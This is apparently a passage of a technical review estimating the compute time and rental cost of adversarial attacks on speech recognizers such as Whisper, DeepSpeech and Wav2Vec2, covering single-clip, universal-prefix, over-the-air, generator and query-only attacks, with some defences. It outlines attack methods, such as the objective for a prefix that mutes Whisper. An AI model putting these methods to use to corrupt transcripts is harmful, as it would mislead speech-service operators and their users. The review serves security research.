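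*Beyond Waveform Robustness* gives a more recent timing. Its untargeted attack on Whisper small took 50 rounds and about ten seconds per utterance on an NVIDIA L20, or 2.8 GPU-hours for 999 clips. The attack alters a more abstract description of the speech, which a separate network called WavLM computes, instead of adding noise to the samples. Another network, a vocoder, then turns the altered description back into audio. WavLM runs only once per clip because the attack changes its output, but each round runs both the vocoder and Whisper forwards and backwards.

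The new attack raised the word error rate on Whisper small from 4.75% to 75.4%. In the same comparison, ordinary gradient descent on the audio samples reached 61.1%, and two elaborate variants of it reached about 78%. The new attack is meant to work on other models, and it does no more damage than those variants when the attacker has the target model's weights.

### The length of the audio

In *FAAG*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to save time by perturbing only the beginning of a clip. They first transcribed the clip and counted how many frames the recognizer used per character, then used this to calculate how much audio the target phrase needed. They crafted the perturbation on that stretch alone and reattached the rest of the clip. The recognizer then outputs the target phrase followed by the remainder of the original speech.

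They compared this with Carlini and Wagner's method, which perturbs the whole clip. Both methods attacked DeepSpeech using a Titan Xp graphics card and ran for 1,000 rounds per clip. The table gives the total time for 100 clips.

| Target phrase | Characters | Whole clip | Beginning only | Share of frames perturbed | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| call john | 10 | 70 min 25 s | 17 min 42 s | 30% | 25% |
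| call john smith | 15 | 70 min 45 s | 26 min 9 s | 46% | 37% |
| call john smith and david | 25 | 71 min 49 s | 41 min 14 s | 70% | 57% |

The time for the beginning-only attacks grows almost exactly in proportion to the length of the perturbed stretch, as expected of a network that processes frames in order. Extrapolating to whole clips gives about 59 minutes, but the whole-clip attacks took 71. Something besides length must have slowed them down, and Miao and colleagues do not discuss it.

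Perturbing only the beginning of the clip took less computation, but it made the perturbation for the 15-character phrase about 6 dB louder by the paper's measure. When the phrase was hidden at the end of the clip, the system transcribed fewer than a quarter of its characters, and hiding it in the middle failed altogether.

The single-clip times in their summary table appear to cover ten repetitions each. The table lists 6 minutes 3 seconds for the whole-clip attack on one recording and 2 minutes 25 seconds for the shorter one. According to a figure caption, each clip was generated ten times, and the introduction gives about two minutes for ten clips. Dividing by ten gives about 36 and 14.5 seconds, close to the 42 and 16 seconds per clip in the runs with 100 clips.

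The times without a GPU need the same correction. On a 16-core processor, the shorter attack took about 2.6 minutes per clip. The whole-clip attack took 6 or 7 minutes, because one table gives 60 minutes for ten repetitions and another gives 70. The GPU was about ten times as fast as the processor, but an attacker with an ordinary workstation could still craft a clip in minutes.

Even after the correction, a whole-clip round took only about 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.72 for Carlini and Wagner on a similar card. Shorter recordings, a later version of DeepSpeech and batching could all have contributed. Since two implementations of the same method can differ this much, a single published time is weak evidence of how fast the method is.

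Perturbing less of the clip saves hardly any computation on Whisper, because padding makes every round take the same amount for any clip of up to 30 seconds. If the encoder processed only the 250 positions that hold five seconds of speech, it would need about a seventh of the arithmetic. An attacker could remove the padding on a private copy, but would then be fitting the perturbation to an input that the real system never processes.

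For audio longer than 30 seconds, computing time rises with the number of windows. An attacker who wants to spoil the transcript of a whole hour has to alter at least 120 windows, which takes four hours at two minutes each on Whisper medium. The attacker may also have to work through the windows in order, because Whisper's timestamps determine where the next window starts and a successful attack can change them. An attacker who needs only one false phrase can leave the other windows unchanged.

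### The length of the target phrase

When Miao and colleagues perturbed the whole clip, lengthening the target phrase from 10 to 25 characters added only 2% to the time. The loss covers all the frames whatever the phrase, so a longer phrase adds little computation. In their faster method, the same change more than doubled the time, because a longer phrase needs a longer stretch of audio.

On Whisper, each extra target token adds less than 0.1% to the computation of a round. If the attacker checks the audio by generating a transcript, each extra token also adds a decoding step to every check. Both additions are small for a short phrase.

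A longer phrase can still be harder to produce, requiring louder noise or more rounds. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character raised the distortion by about 0.1 dB, so going from 10 to 25 characters would add about 1.5 dB. They also observed that longer speech in the carrier made the attack easier, which roughly cancelled the increase, although they could not confirm this statistically. At the extreme of 50 characters per second, where every frame must produce its own character, the average distortion rose to −18 dB.

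Miao and colleagues measured the "success rate" of their whole-clip attacks as the share of characters that came out correctly. It rose from 84% with 10 characters to 89% with 15 and 95% with 25, but this does not show that longer phrases are easier. The number of wrong characters per phrase barely changed, at about 1.6, 1.6 and 1.1, so the rate rose mainly because the phrases were longer. Carlini and Wagner accepted only exact matches and reached 100% with up to five times as many rounds, so the shorter runs of 1,000 rounds produced a weaker result.

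### The size of the model

Olivier and Raj used the same number of attack rounds on every size of Whisper. The table covers the multilingual models. The encoder's work is calculated from the formulas, relative to tiny, which is set to 1. The next two columns give word error rates, first under random noise as strong as the speech (0 dB) and then under an untargeted attack at 40 dB. The last two columns cover the targeted attack, with the number of successes calculated from the published percentages.

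| Model | Encoder work | Random noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Target phrase written | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 1 | 93.2% | 96.1% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| base | 2.4 | 77.9% | 80.4% | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| small | 10 | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 32 | 36.5% | 38.9% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| large | 64 | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

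Untargeted attacks on larger models take more computation per round and cause fewer errors. The attack on the large model takes 64 times as much encoder arithmetic as the attack on the tiny model and causes about a third as many errors. The difference in running time is probably smaller, because overhead takes up much of each round, but Olivier and Raj give times only for the medium model.

The two columns of word error rates are close at every size. An attack at 40 dB does about as much damage as random noise with a hundred times its amplitude. Random noise takes almost no computing to make, so the benefit of the attacker's 200 rounds of computing is that the added sound is quieter.

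Success with the target phrase drops from the tiny model to the small one, then rises again in the larger models. Each figure comes from only 17 sentences, so one sentence changes it by six percentage points. The attack succeeded on 9 sentences with small and 14 with large, and if the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance roughly one time in seven. The four English-only models, with 16, 17, 14 and 13 successes from tiny to medium, also leave the relationship between size and success unclear.

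The models differ more clearly in noise level. The noise in the successful clips was 10 dB higher for large than for tiny, or about three times the amplitude. Attackers could still make the larger multilingual models write the phrase in the same number of rounds, but the added noise was much easier to hear. The average signal-to-noise ratios for medium and large are below the 30 dB that Olivier and Raj required for a success, so the table must include clips that break their rule.

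Another attack needs far fewer rounds. Multilingual Whisper identifies the language before it transcribes, and Olivier and Raj altered the audio to push it towards a wrong language. Thirty rounds were enough at 45 dB, which takes 18 seconds on Whisper medium at 0.6 seconds per round. The word error rate exceeded 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which have little training data, and reached 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. The attack affected English and Italian less. An operator who knows the language in advance can specify it and skip the identification step.

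A smaller decoder gives a model little protection against the crafting of adversarial audio. Large-v3-turbo has the same encoder as large, so by the formulas each round takes only about 10% less arithmetic than on large.

### Hiding the noise from listeners

A quiet perturbation can still be audible at frequencies where the speech has little energy. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) addressed this with frequency masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter ones at nearby frequencies inaudible. They calculated from the original clip how strong the noise could be at each moment and frequency before people would hear it, and used a loss that penalizes noise above this threshold. They attacked Lingvo, a Google recognizer with an autoregressive decoder.

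Hiding the noise below the masking threshold adds computation mainly through extra rounds of optimization. The threshold itself adds little, because it depends only on the original clip and is computed once. Qin and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds to make the recognizer output the target phrase, then 4,000 to move the noise below the threshold. Starting with the masking penalty did not work well, because it is hard to hide a large perturbation and fool the recognizer at the same time.

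To limit checks, they tested the transcript every 10 rounds in the opening stage, then looked for successes every 20 rounds and failures every 50. That makes about 340 checks in 5,000 rounds, compared with 5,000 if they had checked after every round, as Olivier and Raj's targeted attack does.

All 1,000 clips produced their target phrases exactly. In a listening test, 80 people recruited online reported noise in 23% of their answers about the masked clips, compared with 19% for untouched recordings and 66% for clips made by Carlini and Wagner's method. The difference between the masked and untouched clips was not statistically significant. But when listeners compared the two directly, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

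### Loudspeakers and rooms

A perturbation that works in a file usually fails when someone plays it aloud, because the room changes the sound. This change is described by the room impulse response, which is what a microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. Each recorded sample is a weighted sum of the last M samples played, with the M values of the impulse response as the weights. An attacker who does not know the room can simulate many rooms and look for a perturbation that works in most of them.

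Qin and colleagues drew a random simulated room in each round. They then kept modifying the resulting clips to make the noise less audible as well. The table shows how the number of rounds grew and the results of testing the target phrase in 100 simulated rooms that were not used to craft the clips.

| Version | Rounds | Exact target phrase in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise |
|---|---|---|---|
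| Masked only | 5,000 | 0% | 23% (19% for untouched clips) |
| Simulated rooms only | 6,000 | 63% | 100% (6% for untouched clips) |
| Simulated rooms and masking | 16,000 | 50% | 83% (6% for untouched clips) |

Aiming for both properties took more than three times as many rounds as masking alone, and the result was still plainly audible. The number of rounds may also understate the computation, because in the later stages a clip had to fool the recognizer in several of ten random rooms, so each check took ten decodes. Qin and colleagues did not get their clips to work through a real loudspeaker.

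In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) did play their clips aloud. They attacked Kaldi, a toolkit for building recognizers in which a neural network scores speech sounds and a separate search finds the most likely words. Crafting ten seconds of audio took about 80 minutes on an Intel server processor, with 2,000 iterations and a short impulse response of 512 samples. In the published pseudocode, each iteration draws a new room and then takes ten gradient steps, so the attack may have taken 20,000 steps in total. The program stops early if it succeeds, so 80 minutes is the maximum.

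A longer impulse response captures more of the echo, but going from 512 to 8,192 samples made the attack take four times as long, 320 minutes instead of 80. If the time for simulating the room grows in proportion to the response's length, as it does when the weighted sums are calculated directly, the simulation took about 16 of the 80 minutes and 256 of the 320. Calculating the sums with a faster algorithm based on Fourier transforms might avoid most of the increase.

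Schönherr and colleagues made 20 clips for each version and counted those that Kaldi transcribed exactly. In a room where sound died away in 0.42 seconds, five clips worked with the short response and two with the long one. In a room where it took 0.65 seconds, none worked with the short response and two with the long one. The long response lowered the average word error rate against the target phrase in both rooms, so the extra computing helped, especially in the room with more echo. The long response also made the clips noisier, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 3.2 dB compared with 7.6 dB for the short one.

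Because so few attempts succeed, each working clip takes much more time than a single attempt. Twenty attempts of 80 minutes each produced five working clips, or over five hours per clip. With the long response, 20 attempts produced two working clips, or 53 hours per clip, although the attempts can run in parallel on different processors. An attacker also has to play the candidates in a suitable room to find out which ones work.

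Crafting clips for the specific room did not help. With speech as the carrier, clips crafted for the actual laboratory worked in two cases out of 20, compared with five for clips crafted for rooms in general. The numbers are too small to show that general clips are better, but on this evidence an attacker has no reason to spend time measuring the room.

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, used a more computationally demanding method to attack Wav2Vec2, a CTC recognizer. He simulated more than 700 rooms, and in every round he ran the clip through all of them and added up the losses. He also simulated the limited frequency range of loudspeakers and microphones, shifted the clip randomly in time, and gradually increased a masking penalty. Every ten rounds, he checked the transcript in all the rooms.

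Ten thousand rounds took just over two days on an unspecified GPU. Each round took about 17 seconds, but only 25 milliseconds per room, so the number of rooms explains nearly all of the running time. In total, the clip went forwards and backwards through the model seven million times.

The published results come from shorter runs, in which a small portable speaker played each clip ten times to a laptop.

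| Simulated during crafting | Crafting time with light masking | Exact transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency range, rooms and time shifts | 11.5 hours | 4 of 10 |
| Rooms and time shifts | 8.2 hours | 2 of 10 |
| Frequency range and rooms | 5.0 hours | 1 of 10 |
| Frequency range and time shifts | 1.1 hours | 0 of 10 |

Leaving out the rooms cut the time by a factor of ten, but the attack then never succeeded. The other differences are hard to judge because each row appears to come from playing a single clip repeatedly.

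Protopopov was surprised that masking made the attack more effective. Without it, the full simulation finished in one hour and never produced an exact transcript. The improvement may come from additional rounds, because the program stops only when the clip works in every simulated room at the required level of masking, and stronger masking takes more rounds. He reports that the number of rounds grew exponentially as he tightened the masking, and he gave up before the noise became inaudible.

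Perturbing less of the clip saves time here too. Miao and colleagues applied their shortcut to the physical attack that Yakura and Sakuma published in 2018. Perturbing only 64% of the frames cut the crafting time from 30 minutes to 21, and about 71% of the characters were correct with either method.

### The price in dollars

The timings come from very different hardware, so the time per round is a rough measure at best. The times Miao and colleagues report are averages over 100 clips.

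| Attack | Recognizer | Rounds | Hardware | Time per clip | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, target phrase | DeepSpeech | up to 5,000 | GTX 1080 Ti | 1 hour | 0.72 s |
| Miao and colleagues, whole clip | DeepSpeech | 1,000 | Titan Xp | 42 s | 0.04 s |
| Miao and colleagues, first 46% | DeepSpeech | 1,000 | Titan Xp | 16 s | 0.02 s |
| Olivier and Raj, any wrong text | Whisper medium | 200 | A100 | 2 min | 0.6 s |
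| Olivier and Raj, target phrase | Whisper medium | 2,000 | A100 | 25 min | 0.75 s |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, any wrong text | Whisper small | 50 | L20 | 10 s | 0.2 s |
| Protopopov, target phrase through a loudspeaker | Wav2Vec2 | 10,000 | unnamed GPU | 2 days | 17 s |

The lowest price for renting an A100 in overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* was $0.534 an hour in mid-November 2026. At that rate, Olivier and Raj's untargeted attack costs about 2 cents per clip and their targeted attack about 22 cents. The targeted attack worked on 11 of 17 sentences for Whisper medium, so each successful clip costs about 34 cents. Running the untargeted attack on an hour of speech, at two minutes of GPU time per window, would cost a little over $2.

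The lowest listed price is an unreliable measure of what these attacks cost. It had risen by 99% within a week, so the same attacks would have cost about half as much a few days earlier. Most attackers would also pay more than the lowest price.

Pricing the two-day attack at H100 rental rates gives a more cautious estimate. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those rates, two days would cost between $132 and $169. If Protopopov used a slower GPU, the attack would finish sooner on an H100 and cost less than this. His 11.5-hour attack, which worked in four plays out of ten, would cost about $32 at the lower rate.

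Attackers can't count on these prices to fall. Rents normally drop as chips age, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports, using figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that H100 rents had risen 35% since January 2026 and that even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive. Better software and better attacks have more potential to cut the cost.

Two minutes of computing per utterance is too slow to disrupt a live conversation, where an utterance lasts a few seconds. Renting more GPUs doesn't remove the wait, because each round has to start from the result of the one before.

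## Perturbations and generators that work on many clips

An attacker who wants to alter many recordings can run one long optimization and reuse the result. If the optimization takes T and the attacker uses its result on N clips, the crafting cost per clip is

T / N + u

where u is the computation needed for each use. Gradient descent on single clips has no T but a large u, since every new clip takes another few hundred or few thousand rounds.

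The attacker can reuse either a universal perturbation or a generator. A universal perturbation only has to be added to the audio, so u is practically zero. A generator is a neural network that takes a carrier clip and outputs a perturbation for it, so u is the time for one forward pass, often a few milliseconds. Both can work on live speech because the slow computation is done beforehand.

The first universal perturbations for speech covered the whole clip. Raina and colleagues recount that Neekhara and colleagues built one in 2019, and that a year later Li and colleagues removed the need to line the sound up with the speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that attacks on Whisper have since moved towards universal prefixes, which play before the speech. *GhostPrefix* (2026) is a recent example.

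### A sound that silences Whisper

The 0.64-second segment that Raina and colleagues place before the carrier consists of 10,240 samples. They chose the samples s to maximize

Σⱼ log P(y₁ = end of text | s ⊕ xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the training clips xⱼ and ⊕ joins two pieces of audio end to end. The higher this sum, the more likely Whisper is to stop before writing a word. After each step of gradient descent, they cut any sample above 0.02 back to that limit, which keeps the segment quieter than typical speech. To a listener it probably sounds like static.

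They optimized the segment on 2,864 clips (5.3 hours) of audiobook speech and tested it on 2,939 others. Across eight Whisper models, it produced an empty transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of the test clips. The average transcript shrank from nearly 18 words to less than one. A random segment of the same length had no effect.

The segment works on new speech partly because it has few numbers to adjust. A network with millions of weights can memorize its training clips, but a segment of 10,240 samples can store little about them. Raina and colleagues found that longer training only made the attack stronger. The same segments also muted at least 92% of clips from TED talks, BBC programmes and a collection of volunteer recordings. They worked less reliably when Whisper translated foreign speech into English. The segment for the tiny model muted over 94% of clips in all four languages tested, but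 the one for the medium model muted only 10.5% of French clips and 50.7% of German ones.

Most failures were on longer speech. For the medium model, the clips that still produced text averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the muted clips. The attack still cut the transcripts of the unmuted clips to 25 words on average, almost entirely by deleting words.

### How the training cost grows with the model

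An epoch is one pass through all 2,864 training clips. The table shows the published A100 hours and epochs, the time per epoch calculated from them, and the success rate for the multilingual version of each model.

| Model | Parameters | Epochs | A100 hours | Seconds per epoch | Clips muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 million | 40 | 0.45 | 41 | 99.6% |
| base | 74 million | 40 | 0.92 | 83 | 99.5% |
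| small | 244 million | 120 | 2.6 | 78 | 98.7% |
| medium | 769 million | 160 | 8.4 | 189 | 97.8% |

From tiny to medium, the total time rises about 19-fold and the number of parameters about 20-fold. The match is partly a coincidence, because the time per epoch rises only 4.7-fold and the number of epochs rises fourfold. By the formulas, medium's encoder does 32 times as much arithmetic per window as tiny's, so the small models probably leave much of the GPU idle.

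The difference in optimization between medium and the other models was also larger than the difference in epochs, because memory limits forced Raina and colleagues to use batches of 4 clips for medium and 16 for the others. Each epoch on medium therefore had four times as many updates. In total, the medium segment took about 115,000 updates and the tiny one about 7,200, a 16-fold difference.

They did not attack Whisper large. Its encoder does twice as much arithmetic as Whisper medium's, so 160 epochs would take about 17 hours, and a larger model might need more epochs.

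Some runs also fail. The multilingual base model needed two random starting points before the segment was strong enough, and the English-only version needed three. If the published 0.92 hours covers a single run, the two runs for the multilingual model took nearly two hours.

Each segment works on only one model. Segments for tiny and medium muted no clips on the other sizes. Raina and colleagues suggest that each model represents the end-of-text token differently in relation to ordinary words because no real sound corresponds to it. They measured these differences, but the measure doesn't reliably predict whether models can share a segment. By this measure, the English-only tiny and base models are too different to share one, yet a segment optimized against tiny, base and small together muted over 98% of clips on both tiny and base, and none on small.

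The shared segment was the best of three attempts. At the speeds in the table, three such attempts would take about 20 hours, while separate segments for the tiny and base models take 1.4 hours. A shared segment is therefore worth the extra computing only if the attacker doesn't know which model the operator runs.

Using one perturbation for two attacks also spreads the computation. *DUAP* (2026) optimizes a universal perturbation on 500 clips to make a recognizer mistranscribe speech and a speaker-identification system misidentify the speaker. It counts the transcription attack as successful if the character error rate against the original transcript is at least 50%.

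### When a universal perturbation pays for itself

The 8.4 hours for Whisper medium are enough time for about 250 of the untargeted single-clip attacks that Olivier and Raj timed on the same model and type of GPU, or 20 of their targeted ones. The universal segment makes the model output no text, while the single-clip attacks make it output wrong text or a chosen phrase. The segment therefore can't replace targeted attacks for an attacker who needs a particular phrase.

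The comparison in hours also depends on the software. Training the segment took 458,000 forward and backward runs, at about 0.07 seconds each. Olivier and Raj's untargeted attack took 0.6 seconds per round, about nine times as long. Training the segment took as many runs as about 2,300 untargeted attacks or 230 targeted ones. This comparison is a better estimate for an attacker whose software is equally fast for both.

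A single-clip attack that only muted the recognizer might need fewer rounds, since it has to change only one token. That would raise the break-even point further. But Olivier and Raj found the first token especially hard to change, so they doubled its weight in their loss.

Their attack on Whisper's language detection has a universal version and a single-clip version. The universal version is a 30-second perturbation optimized on 70 sentences for 2,000 epochs, or 140,000 rounds. At 0.6 seconds per round, that takes about 23 hours on Whisper medium. The single-clip version takes 18 seconds per clip, so the universal one saves computing time only after about 4,700 clips.

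The universal perturbation is also weaker and somewhat louder than the single-clip version, raising the word error rate by only 20 to 40 percentage points at 40 dB. An attacker with a few hundred finished recordings would do better to attack them one by one, but the universal version is more useful for live speech.

Both cost little money. At the A100 rental price used earlier, the muting segment for Whisper medium costs about $4.50. Over 10,000 clips, that averages 0.045 cents and three seconds of GPU time per clip.

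### Shorter and quieter segments

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested how quiet and short an attacker can make the segment. They used the English-only tiny and small models, with 500 training clips and at most 45 minutes on an A40 GPU per run. When they lowered the amplitude limit from 0.02 to 0.005, a 12 dB reduction, the segment still muted 100% of clips on tiny and 98% on small. Halving the 0.005 limit reduced these figures to 74% and 9%. At the 0.005 limit, a 0.4-second segment muted 80% of clips on tiny and 95% on small, and a 0.3-second segment muted 38% and 69%.

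These thresholds are rough, because most results come from a single run on only 250 test clips. Two of the tables give 80.4% and 99.5% for tiny at what the text describes as the same settings. The savings may not extend to larger models, because success fell faster on them when Raina and colleagues shortened their segments. It also fell faster on multilingual versions than on English-only ones.

Wong and Shen also tried a looser goal, "partial suppression", which rewards an end-of-text token at any of the first few steps, so Whisper may write a few words before stopping. On the tiny model, this helped with short segments, leaving 88% of transcripts empty at 0.3 seconds, compared with 38% when they optimized for an empty transcript. It did worse with quiet segments, leaving 43% empty at an amplitude limit of 0.0025, compared with 74%.

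For the small model, the final comparison lists 99.5% empty transcripts but an average length of 123, about the same as without an attack. These can't both be true, and the entries for the two models look swapped. If so, partial suppression did slightly better than complete suppression on tiny and had no effect on small, where Wong and Shen report that the optimization failed to converge. They call the evidence for partial suppression promising, but it comes mainly from the smallest Whisper model.

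### Generators that imitate a slow attack

Unlike a universal perturbation, a generator can adapt to the speech, but in a live attack it can use only what the speaker has already said to perturb what comes next. Waiting longer gives the generator more information but leaves less speech to alter.

*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to imitate a slower attack. The target is a small system that recognizes ten spoken commands in one-second clips. The slower attack adds five 0.01-second bursts of noise and chooses their start times with an evolutionary search. With 10 candidates and 75 iterations, the search runs the target about 750 times per clip. Gong and colleagues applied the search to more than 20,000 clips, which took about 15 million runs of the target. They then trained a recurrent network to predict the five start times from the part of the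 clip received so far.

During a live attack, the network updates its prediction every 0.01 seconds, and the attacker plays each burst when its predicted time arrives. The live attack changed the recognized command in up to 43.5% of clips, compared with 90.5% for the slow search. The start times were off by an average of 0.114 seconds in live use and 0.109 seconds when the network had the whole clip, so most of the timing error came from imperfect imitation.

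The generator saves no computing until the attacker has used it on more than 20,000 clips, because training it required running the slow search on that many. If only successful attacks count, the number roughly doubles. An attacker would build it for speed, since a search that runs the target 750 times can't finish while someone is speaking. The demonstration is still far from an attack on ordinary transcription, because the target chooses among ten words, the noise is audible as a buzz, and the experiments did not model the path through the air.

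A generator can also learn directly from the target's loss instead of copying a slow attack. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) reports one that produces a perturbation in under 7 milliseconds, up to 24 times as fast as other generators and 18,900 times as fast as Carlini and Wagner's method. These figures imply that Carlini and Wagner's method takes about two minutes per clip. The ratios leave out the time to train the generator, and each hour of training would take as long as about 27 of those two-minute attacks. The generator also targets sound classifiers and speaker verification, where the attacker has to change one decision instead of a whole transcript.

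### Forecasting the next words

In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attack Wav2Vec 2.0, a CTC recognizer, by using a language model to predict what a speaker will say next. The attacker records one to four seconds of speech and transcribes it with a copy of the recognizer. Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, then continues the text by up to 15 tokens. A generator with 7.3 million parameters takes the recorded sound, the transcript and the predicted text, and outputs a three-second perturbation for the speech that follows, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB.

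On an A100, the recognizer took 5.9 milliseconds on average, the generator 3.3, and the forecast 654. The total of 663 milliseconds is short enough to produce three seconds of noise before the next three seconds are over. But the speaker keeps talking during the forecast, so the perturbation can't start right after the recording ends.

The main result, a rise in word error rate from 2% to 35.6%, assumes one second of recorded speech and no delay. Xie and colleagues also tested delays of 0.5 and 1 second, and compared the attack with a generator that uses only the sound and with a universal perturbation. The table gives the word error rate averaged over the four recording lengths.

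| Perturbation | Time to compute | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with forecast | 663 ms | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Generator with sound only | about 3 ms | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Universal | none | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |

An attacker who uses the forecast faces a delay of roughly 0.7 seconds, so the realistic error rate is 17% to 19%. The sound-only generator can start almost immediately and reaches 15.6%, and the universal perturbation reaches 13.8% with no computation during the attack. The forecast gains only a few percentage points, and part of that gain could be chance, because each setting comes from one training run and the test clips differ slightly between delays.

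The forecast may also help for some reason other than correct guesses. Xie and colleagues trained another version that received the recognizer's transcript of the words actually spoken in the next three seconds. With one second of recorded speech and no delay, it reached only 23.5%, compared with 35.6% for the version that received guessed words. If the accuracy of the guesses matters so little, a smaller and faster language model might do just as well, and would shorten the delay.

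Adding the forecast also makes training slower. One run took 15.5 hours on an A100, compared with 3.2 hours for the version given the actual words, so running the language model probably accounts for most of the time. The sound-only generator took 1.4 hours, though on a faster H100. With u at 0.66 seconds per use, training accounts for most of the computation for crafting until the attacker has generated about 84,000 perturbations.

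The trained generator had little effect on Whisper. Its perturbations raised the average word error rate from about 2% to 11.3% on HuBERT, another CTC recognizer, but only from about 4% to 4.4% on Whisper small. With a universal perturbation, a generator trained on HuBERT, or a generator given the actual words, the error rate on Whisper small was still at most 4.6%.

Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder can use context to correct damaged sounds, and that its encoder can use the clean audio on both sides of the three-second stretch. Their results show only that perturbations made for CTC recognizers fail on Whisper. Gradient descent against Whisper works well, so a generator trained on Whisper might also work, but they did not train one.

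### Long speech and repeated sounds

All these methods lose effect as the speech gets longer. With the forecasting attack's best setting, the median word error rate was 93% for sentences of 6 to 15 words but 27% for longer ones, because the three-second perturbation covered a smaller share of them. Repeating the attack is difficult because the attacker's microphone picks up the noise along with the speech, leaving no clean recording for the next forecast. A universal perturbation doesn't require a recording, so an attacker can keep playing it.

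Long recordings pose a different problem for a muting segment, because it reaches only one Whisper window. The test clips of Raina and colleagues averaged about six seconds and fitted into a single window, but an hour-long file has about 120, and the attacker would have to insert a copy into each. The copies take no extra optimization, but they interrupt the speech with bursts of static. They also have to be well timed, since Wong and Shen found that segments inserted half a second into the clip muted only 8% of clips on the small model and 0.5% on tiny.

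The attacker also gives up control over the text. The attacker can train a universal perturbation to produce a target phrase, but each new phrase needs its own training run. That computation is worthwhile only if the attacker reuses the phrase many times, and few attacks need the same false sentence in hundreds of different recordings. Perturbations that silence or garble the transcript are much better suited to reuse.

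Operators can remove some of these sounds with a low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies. When Wong and Shen applied one with a 7 kHz cut-off, the segment muted 35% of clips on the tiny model instead of all of them, and the word error rate on unaltered speech stayed the same. A stricter 5 kHz filter worked less well, leaving 55% muted, so some of the effect may be chance. Mu-law compression, a telephony method that stores samples less precisely, had no effect. Wong and Shen did not optimize the segment with the filter in place, but an attacker who expects a filter can include it in every round of optimization with almost no extra computation.

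A fixed sound is also easy to recognize once the operator has a copy. Searching a 30-second window for a known segment takes roughly 100 million operations, less than 0.01% of what Whisper large needs to transcribe the window. If the operator blocks that segment, the attacker must train another, which for Whisper medium takes about 8.4 hours and costs about $4.50. Searching for a known segment doesn't work against a generator, whose output differs for every clip. Raina and colleagues found that Whisper's test for silence never reported "no speech" on a clip that the attack had muted, so even without a copy of the segment, an operator could flag any empty transcript that lacks this result.

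## Attacks that can only query the service

An attacker who lacks the recognizer's weights can't compute gradients and has to learn from the answers the service sends back. The crafting cost in money is then

Q · max(T, T₀) · p

where Q is the number of queries, T is the length of each submitted clip, T₀ is the shortest length the service bills for, and p is the price per second of audio. At $0.006 per minute, OpenAI's estimate for gpt-4o-transcribe, a second of audio costs a hundredth of a cent. One round of Olivier and Raj's attack on Whisper medium costs about the same at the A100 rental price used earlier. A round of gradient descent shows the attacker how to change every sample in the clip, however, while a query yields only a line of text. Black-box attacks therefore tend to need many more steps.

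Queries also take time. In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) waited an average of 0.29 seconds for an answer from Google's service, 0.58 from Microsoft's and 1.35 from IBM's. Amazon's took 26.31 seconds because the audio first had to go through a storage service. Ten thousand queries sent one after another would take about 48 minutes at Google and three days at Amazon. An attacker can send queries in parallel if they don't depend on each other's answers, but Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *ALIF* that frequent queries with similar audio may set off the operator's intrusion detection.

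### Why a search takes so many queries

If the service returns the recognizer's score for the target phrase, the attacker can change one audio sample slightly, query again and see how the score changes. A one-second clip at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples, so estimating the whole gradient this way takes about 16,000 queries, and the attacker can use the result for only one small step. An attacker who has the model's weights can get the same information from one forward and one backward pass.

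Most attacks use fewer queries per step by changing all the samples at once in random directions. Guo and colleagues used 30 directions per estimate. These cover less than 0.2% of the dimensions of a one-second clip, so on average they capture that share of the gradient's squared length, and the attacker needs many more steps. With either method, the total number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of values the attacker is searching over.

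A genetic search, which evolves a pool of altered clips, needs no gradient. Alzantot and colleagues used one to attack a single-word recognizer in 2018, taking a median of 37 seconds per clip. Full transcription is much harder to attack. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Taori and colleagues combined a genetic search with gradient estimates against DeepSpeech and succeeded on only 35% of clips, using about 300,000 queries per clip. A later method raised the success rate to 98% but needed about as many queries. Both methods use scores from DeepSpeech's last layer, which commercial services don't expose.

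### Searching with the final text alone

If a service returns only text, a small change to the audio usually leaves the transcript unchanged, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. Occam, an attack by Zheng and colleagues, avoids this problem by starting with synthetic speech that the service already transcribes as the target phrase. It then moves the audio step by step towards a harmless carrier, such as a song, and keeps a change only if the service still returns the target phrase.

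Occam makes the search manageable by dividing the samples into groups and working on one group at a time, adjusting the group size as it goes. It also uses the changes that have worked to guide later ones. Zheng and colleagues tested ten commands on each of five services (Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek), with 30,000 queries per clip, or 10,000 at Google. Every attack succeeded, and the average signal-to-noise ratio was 14.4 dB, which means the carrier had about five times the amplitude of the perturbation.

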